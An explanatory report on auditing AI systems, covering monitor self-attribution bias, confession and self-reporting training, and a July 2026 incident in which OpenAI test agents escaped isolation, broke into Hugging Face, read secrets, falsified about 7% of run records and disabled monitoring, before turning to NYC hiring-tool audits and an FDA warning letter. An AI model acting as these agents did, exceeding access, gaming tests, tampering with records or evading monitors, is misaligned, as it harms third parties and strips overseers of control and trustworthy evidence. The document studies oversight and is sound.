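Experiments suggest that a model's leniency towards an action depends on how the action is presented. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge the correctness or risk of actions in four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models more often failed to report a bad action when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that the action came from the same model did not have this effect.

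This is fairly encouraging for OpenAI's design, in which a separate monitor reads the record afterwards, and less encouraging for having agents review their own work before submitting it. It doesn't settle the objection about collusion, because these models were being lenient, not protecting a shared aim. Khullar and colleagues also warn developers that testing a monitor on a fixed set of examples can make it look more reliable than it will be when it judges its own actions, because it didn't produce those examples.

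monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test whether its monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent and deserve trust. OpenAI has agreed to a pilot.

### Agents that report their own breaches

In a narrower form of self-audit, the agent reports on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered a request, the researchers asked it for a "confession", which listed the instructions the answer should have followed, stated whether it had followed each one and noted any doubts. During training, a separate model scored the confession for honesty alone. That score never affected the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating did not lower that reward.

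*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even when the model can fool the scorer. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance. Training on the answer then favours cheating. In the confession, a lie might also succeed half the time, but the truth is easy to tell and verify because the model can point to the cheat. If the scorer accepts an honest admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average than lying.

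OpenAI tried this with a deliberately weak scorer. The model learned to get higher scores than its answers deserved, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of breaches. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its breaches if it had broken instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it had done so in a fifth of them. Most of the missing confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. An auditor therefore can't use confessions to find errors that the agent doesn't know about.

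In a follow-up with a somewhat improved version, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model considerably more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction when it had misbehaved, but made little difference when it had behaved well. The exception was a test for deliberate underperformance, where the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not why it gave them. In many comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions helped. They also caution that a model may confess honestly about what people ask but not about what nobody thought to ask.

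Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, had agents report their own misbehavior during the task instead of afterwards. They instructed agents to pursue a hidden side task in 45 simulated settings, then added a call to a reporting tool next to each action that served the side task. They trained three models on roughly 400 pairs of examples each and tested them in 15 new settings, measuring the share of runs in which the agent completed the hidden task undetected.

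| Model | Before | With self-reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong, while the separate monitors in the comparison were run at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, 20 million harmless runs would produce a million false alarms, so a company like OpenAI would have to set a much stricter threshold for raising an alarm and accept that the monitors would miss more misconduct.

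Even with this generous allowance, the stronger monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported themselves. Self-reports did best when each action looked normal in isolation, as when an agent kept choosing expensive flights. The monitor did as well or better when a single action revealed the attack, such as downloading malicious software. Lee and colleagues also searched for instructions that would defeat each method. Neither held up fully, but using both together worked best because instructions that defeated one usually didn't defeat the other.

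The researchers had told these agents to misbehave, but a real agent might go wrong for other reasons. Lee and colleagues therefore also put trained agents in charge of a fictional company's inbox, where the agents discovered that an executive was pushing to replace them. Some misbehaved without being told to, and the training still reduced the share of harmful acts that went undetected. More training examples reduced that share further.

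## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: warning signs and an outside investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents did not cover the test, and its staff saw several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in but did not end the test. Hugging Face shut the agents out and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then let three outside investigators examine the agents' records. California sued the company in November.

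### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible, and the incident began with those. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

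OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, which they also used to reach the internet. They turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material that would help them pass.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. Around 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

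### How long each step took

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Time from the break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents in training use the server to reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices | 45 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue | 14 days before |
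| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, staff open a security incident and take the server offline | 5 days before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt server | 3 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's servers for the first time | |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | 2 days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 5 days after |
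| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises another alert | 8 days after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to shut the test down | 8 days after |
| 20 July | The two companies link their cases | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident | 10 days after |

Hugging Face cut the intruders off on 13 July, so it must have detected them in less than three days. OpenAI's delay depends on which event marks the start of the fault. The alert that led it to stop the test came 8 days after the break-in, 11.5 days after the agents regained internet access, and almost 54 days after the first unauthorised access in May.

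One could also argue that OpenAI discovered the problem on 27 June, because the staff who investigated that alert learned what the agents were doing and could have recommended stopping them. That would make the detection delay about a month. Staff took the server offline eight days after the alert, but OpenAI did not start shutting down the test until 22 days after the alert.

The companies took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to realise that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that attack, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during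 its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation.

Each company therefore held part of the evidence, and matching the parts took about a day once somebody had a reason to compare them. OpenAI was lucky to get that reason, because if the agents had left its systems alone, finding the link might have depended on Hugging Face tracing the server's name.

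The test ran for another five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. An agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

### Who received the warnings

OpenAI used its reasoning monitors on most of its internal coding and on many training runs, but not on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alerts came from conventional monitoring, which tracks things like network traffic, accounts and whether servers are working. It can detect odd computer behaviour but doesn't read an agent's explanation of what it is trying to do.

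Even so, an internal team at OpenAI saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to the first security alert also identified the message board and worked out which test the agents belonged to. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but the alert may have seemed routine because a test in which agents are asked to hack is bound to trigger security alerts.

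On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and told the supplier about the flaw. These were sensible steps for a security fault, but they did not explain the agents' behaviour. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

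Nobody at Knight Capital acted on the 97 emails, whereas OpenAI's staff read their alerts, investigated them and got many of the facts right, so better alarms would do less to fix this failure. They had no rule that a test must stop when agents escape their isolation, and no person who would be told about every escape. All three security alerts also arrived on weekends, when fewer senior people are likely to be at work, though OpenAI doesn't name this as a cause.

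On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying blog post that differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have".

### What other safeguards might have caught

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have made a large difference. It replayed some of the agents' runs through auto-review, a feature in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In a separate experiment, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when they had the same instructions and software as customers' versions. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

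The claim about the monitor is plausible because the agents were open about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which even a fairly simple monitor could have flagged.

But OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what to look for and had used the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. The evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would have produced hundreds of false alerts. A day's notice helps only if the person who receives it stops the test, and the staff on duty on 27 June had two weeks' notice.

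OpenAI's new rules deal with this last problem more directly. The company now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the approach staff took in June, when they looked for a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also working on a way to shut tests down automatically when nobody answers.

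If both half-hours ran in full, the agents would have an hour before a pause. On 11 July, they shared working Hugging Face credentials with each other only 26 minutes after the first leak. But they did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until about eleven and a half hours after the leak, so a pause at the end of that hour would have come too late to stop the first theft but would have prevented most of the damage.

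This depends on the monitors staying on. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### An inspection by invitation

People began calling for an outside account almost immediately. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

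On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their findings four weeks after the agreement. By the end they had about 1,300 run records, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.

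OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents, including one that OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the terms and say whether important material was missing. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 for each run record.

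The investigators' picture changed a great deal as they obtained more records.

| Visit | Run records available | What the investigators could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, later about 285 | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better account of the agents' reasoning, from records that covered only about 30% of the activity in the attack |
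| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete account, including the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 records by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR checked them by taking a random sample of messages from the board and looking in the records for the agent that wrote each one. Most of the agents that wrote the messages about the attack were missing from the records. METR asked for a broader set, and OpenAI at first said this would take too long. After METR described the gap in its draft, OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, found a similar result and supplied the rest of the records.

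On the last visit METR repeated the exercise with 100 messages and traced 99 of them to an agent in the records. It concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the records captured only a little over 90% of that activity because many records had gaps. Tracing a random sample can help any auditor who has to rely on evidence chosen by the audited party, although here OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the records.

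### What the investigators found

Before METR published, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. METR added the numbers of agents and messages and gave a different account of the motive.

Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were after the answers to the test, and OpenAI's August blog post also lists looking up solutions as a primary driver. METR thinks most of the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. It had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' runs. Many agents wanted both, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. If METR is right, a developer can't prevent a repeat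 just by hiding the answers better. Many of the agents were also wasting their effort, because they already had the code they needed and were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's scoring system didn't perform.

METR also searched for agents that had thought about warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did. One decided that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to do it. These agents had little reason to think that anyone would read a report. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents reliably reported their own misbehaviour, but the researchers had given them a reporting tool and trained them to use it.

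The finding with the widest consequences for auditing is that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the run records, which auditors use as evidence. The true share may be higher, because the cases METR noticed were small, obvious tests, and careful falsification would be harder to notice. METR's first general search for deception missed these cases, which were found only on the third visit.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI missed these cases or its monitors used different records from the ones it gave METR.

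An audit of agents isn't independent if the agents control the evidence. An auditor should therefore find out whether an agent could have altered its own record, and compare that record with one the agent couldn't reach, such as the logs of the company at the other end of a connection. When the record was copied also matters. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but can't rule it out.

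More encouragingly, METR found no sign that agents had tried to falsify their reasoning. In this incident, the agents' recorded reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the record of their actions.

The investigators couldn't read everything because many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This made METR dependent on OpenAI's software, although it had avoided taking the company's money. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but doubts that it would have caught one.

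### Whether the terms were fair

These terms are easy to criticise. OpenAI chose the period, supplied all the records, commented on several drafts and could delete passages. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used.

The limited scope of METR's investigation is a more serious problem than the deletions. The investigation did not cover the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or how OpenAI investigated and responded. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which it hadn't seen before publication. The account of who received each warning, and why nobody stopped the test, therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

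METR concedes that its work depends on strong working relationships with AI companies. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

METR says it stands by its conclusions and that the redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It considers early access for independent researchers very valuable and praises OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more than a thousand unredacted records. It calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

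The three visits give reason to trust METR's findings on the questions it was allowed to ask. METR could not demand records, but it could tell readers that records were missing, and OpenAI twice invited it back to address gaps described in its drafts. This freedom did not extend to questions outside the scope, so the investigation provides good evidence about how the agents behaved but almost none about OpenAI's own conduct.

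OpenAI has since said that it "commissioned" the report, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The word suggests a client hiring a firm, which fits OpenAI's control over the dates and the text but doesn't reflect METR's refusal of a fee.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has legal powers that METR lacked. His office announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

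According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If so, an investigator with the power to compel evidence has obtained much less than the three OpenAI invited. The state asked for more, including details of every similar incident, and could use the answers against the company in court. A company has good reason to be more open with an inspector who can't punish it. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

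The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

The state and OpenAI disagree about how the company discovered the incident. The complaint says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. The two companies' logs and emails should show which account is correct, but METR's investigation did not cover the question.

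California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is at an early stage, and no court has yet tested the claims.

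## Annual audits and inspectors' findings: New York hiring tools and a US drug maker

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, whereas the investigations of OpenAI followed a serious incident. Employers may not use software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the world's first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023.

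These are decision tools rather than agents. A typical one reads a job application and returns a score or a recommendation, and a person acts on it. But the law has been in force long enough for outsiders to check what employers and the city did, and many of the problems they found would also affect audits of agents.

### What the bias audit measures

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Dividing that by the rate of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio:

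impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives a worked example. A tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. It also selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor must also compare combinations of sex and race, such as Asian women with white men.

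American employers usually judge these numbers by the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official answers to common questions, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

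### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects everyone over 50 could get a perfect result. The calculations also don't test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) reports that some auditors who do this work say it isn't a holistic evaluation of a hiring tool.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sound, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. But Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly those of indigenous groups.

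Combining data can hide bias too. Several employers that use the same tool may pool their records for a single audit, even if they hire for different kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing a ratio for one position from a ratio for all positions combined. A made-up example with two jobs shows how much the difference can matter.

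| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse worker | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 for women |
| Office assistant | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 for men |
| Both jobs pooled | 75 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool strongly favours one sex for each job, but the pooled audit finds no difference at all.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias among the highest scores. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if everyone in the top 5% is a man and the employer interviews only that 5%.

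The rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. An auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but one of them still chooses the auditor.

Finally, New York requires a new audit only after a year has passed. An employer can rely on a January audit even if the vendor replaced the model in February. Malta's certification scheme, by contrast, requires a new audit after a material change.

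### Who decides whether the law applies

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law covers their hiring tools. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each. It doesn't apply if another employer uses the same tool but gives the score 30% and work experience 40%. An applicant can't tell the two employers apart, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge an employer's decision.

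In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched for audits of hiring tools and for the notices that employers must give applicants about using them. They checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The study can't establish how many of the about 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

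The sample has biases in both directions. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, which could make posting look more common than it was.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several audit providers also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

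Withholding an unfavorable audit may cost these employers less than publishing it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Most published audits will be favorable if the law requires companies to publish evidence against themselves but doesn't protect those that comply or reliably catch those that don't.

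### One possible violation or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In September 2024, the department said it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,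 NYC Promises Improvements* that these cases concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

The department has not confirmed the 17 possible violations, which may involve fewer than 17 companies. But both sets of reviewers examined the same companies, so the gap between their findings is striking. The Comptroller blamed the gap partly on the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook and to consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

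If all 17 were real and included the one that the department found, its review caught 1 in 17, or about 6%. If the department repeated that review every year, the delay formula for regular reviews would give a mean detection delay of 16.5 years. This estimate is optimistic, because reviewers who skip the same checks every year will probably keep missing the same things.

Both counts came from active reviews, so the difference between them reflects how carefully each office looked. Complaints had brought in too little to be relied on. To complain, an applicant has to know that an employer used a tool, suspect a violation and work out where to report it. The city asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, but applicants who received no notice are unlikely to know either. Applicants would also be unable to see many of the faults on the Comptroller's list, such as an auditor's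 financial interest in the vendor.

The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, to see whether complaints reached the department, and 75% did not. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

Even the Comptroller's more careful review did not cover employers that had published no audits, because all 32 companies in it had already published them. To find the other employers, an inspector would need to know who uses the tools, but the city has no central collection of audits or register of tools. The Comptroller recommended looking for leads elsewhere, such as in federal discrimination cases that name a vendor or an employer.

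The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations by means other than complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations on the Comptroller's list.

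Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. Either way, the department needed no special power to read the audits that companies had posted on their websites, and it did that badly.

The department has since become more assertive. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has more money and staff, a new division for research and data analysis, and a new commissioner who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to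 assume that little enforcement means low risk, because structured reviews can find violations that individual complaints don't.

### What carries over to AI agents

An impact ratio would be a poor way to audit an agent. It could show that a recruitment agent rejected too many women, but not that the agent promised a candidate a salary nobody had approved or emailed one applicant's file to another. The auditor needs records of the agent's runs to find those faults.

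AI agents would raise the same problem of scope. If a rule covered only agents that make decisions "without human involvement", companies could escape it by having an employee click "approve" at the end. An employee with approval fatigue might click without checking, which would change the agent's legal status without changing its behaviour. Wright and colleagues suggest defining covered tools by their purpose instead, regardless of how the employer says it uses the output. A rule for agents could similarly depend on what they have permission to do, such as send payments or reject applicants, which an inspector can check in the system's settings.

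Complaints are also an unreliable way to detect many faults in agents. Customers will notice when an agent charges them twice, but not when it reads their medical records unnecessarily, so an organisation that counts complaints could miss a serious privacy fault.

### The drug maker that relied on AI agents

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does inspect actively. From 28 to 30 October 2025, its investigators visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA's resulting warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, describes insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors.

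Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each drug. The FDA faulted the firm for not reviewing these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the rules.

The investigators also found that Purolea had never done process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug of the right quality. The law requires this before a company distributes the drug. Purolea replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

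This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist reports that the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to cite misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation.

The FDA didn't explain in the letter what prompted the inspection or list what its investigators asked to see. But its findings give a fair idea of what they examined, because each concerns something a drug maker should have been able to show them.

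| What the investigators checked | What was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Finished drugs | Tests of each batch for harmful microbes before release |
| Ingredients | Adequate tests of identity, purity, strength and quality |
| Suppliers' certificates | Any check that the suppliers' own tests were reliable |
| Batch records | A review by the firm's quality staff before release |
| Manufacturing process | Validation before the firm distributed its drugs |
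| Documents written by AI agents | A human review of their accuracy and compliance |

Most of these failures don't require AI, and Purolea might have broken the same rules with a bad template from the internet. The agents seem to have given the firm false confidence. It had official-looking procedures and believed it was complying.

An audit that only compared the firm's work with the firm's own procedures could have missed the lack of validation, because those procedures didn't require validation. The investigators found the problem because they checked against their own list of requirements. An agent that checks its own work can miss violations in the same way if it relies on the same incomplete knowledge of the rules to do the work and to check it. OpenAI's confessions had a similar limit.

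Purolea is the only source for the claim that the agent never mentioned validation. The FDA doesn't describe any records of the agent's runs in its letter, so a reader can't tell whether the firm asked the agent for a full list of requirements or ignored part of an answer. The firm was liable either way, because the FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for its drugs whatever advice it received, but someone trying to improve the agent would need those records.

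### What Purolea had to do

Purolea had already responded to the investigators' initial list of observations, but the FDA found the response inadequate because it lacked supporting documents. By the time of the warning letter, the firm had stopped making drugs. Some of its products were still on sale and had not expired, and the inspection came too late for drugs that customers had already used.

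The FDA gave Purolea 15 working days to respond in writing. The firm had to identify every discontinued drug and its last day of manufacture, explain how it would verify the products still on the market, and promise to notify the agency before restarting production. If it restarts, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for manufacturing compliance. The FDA also said the firm should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and check that the corrections had worked. The agency may inspect again, and if the problems continue, it can seek to seize products or ask a court for an injunction.

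The letter came 22 weeks after the investigators left, but they had already told Purolea about the missing validation during the visit. Nobody can calculate the full detection delay without knowing when the firm first sold a drug made by an unvalidated process.

### How the FDA chooses when to inspect

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to inspect drug factories on a schedule based on risk. Until 2012, the law required inspections of US factories every two years. The FDA now considers factors such as a factory's record of violations and recalls, how dangerous its drugs could be, and whether it has been inspected in the past four years. The agency also inspects some factories before it approves a new drug, and others "for cause", for example after a complaint or a recall.

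The FDA's inspection of Purolea was probably either routine or for cause. A pre-approval inspection is unlikely, because the two products the FDA names in the letter had no approved applications.

A risk-based schedule can shorten the detection delay where a fault would do the most harm, without adding inspectors. Suppose an agency can carry out 100 inspections a year and oversees 200 factories, of which 50 are high-risk. If it treats them all alike, it visits each factory every two years. If it visits the 50 high-risk factories every year, it has 50 visits left for the other 150, so it inspects each of those every three years. Faults at the low-risk factories can then go undetected for longer, so the schedule helps only if the agency has judged the risks correctly.

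The FDA also needs to know which factories to inspect, so drug makers must register their plants and list their products with the agency. New York's inspectors have no such list of hiring tools. Few organisations could give an inspector a complete list of their AI agents either.

### Regulators with agents of their own

Some regulators, including the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, are now building AI agents for their own supervisory work. The FDA launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 and said it was already using the tool to identify high-priority targets for inspection. In December 2025 the agency gave staff tools for building agents, with inspections among the intended uses.

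Agents could help most where the evidence is already in documents. An agent could compare every trading firm's annual self-assessment with the full list of duties and flag gaps like those the FCA found in 2025. In New York, an agent could read every published bias audit each week, check its date, recalculate the ratios and look for missing groups. That would replace an occasional review of 32 companies with something close to continuous external inspection, although it wouldn't find employers that had published nothing.

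Visits are harder to speed up. Suppose an inspection takes ten working days, with three on site and seven spent on preparation and writing. If agents cut the seven days to two, the same team can carry out twice as many inspections. Even if agents did all the desk work instantly, the three days on site would limit the team to about three times as many. An agent with Purolea's documents might have found that there was no validation report, but someone had to visit the Livonia site to see the insects.

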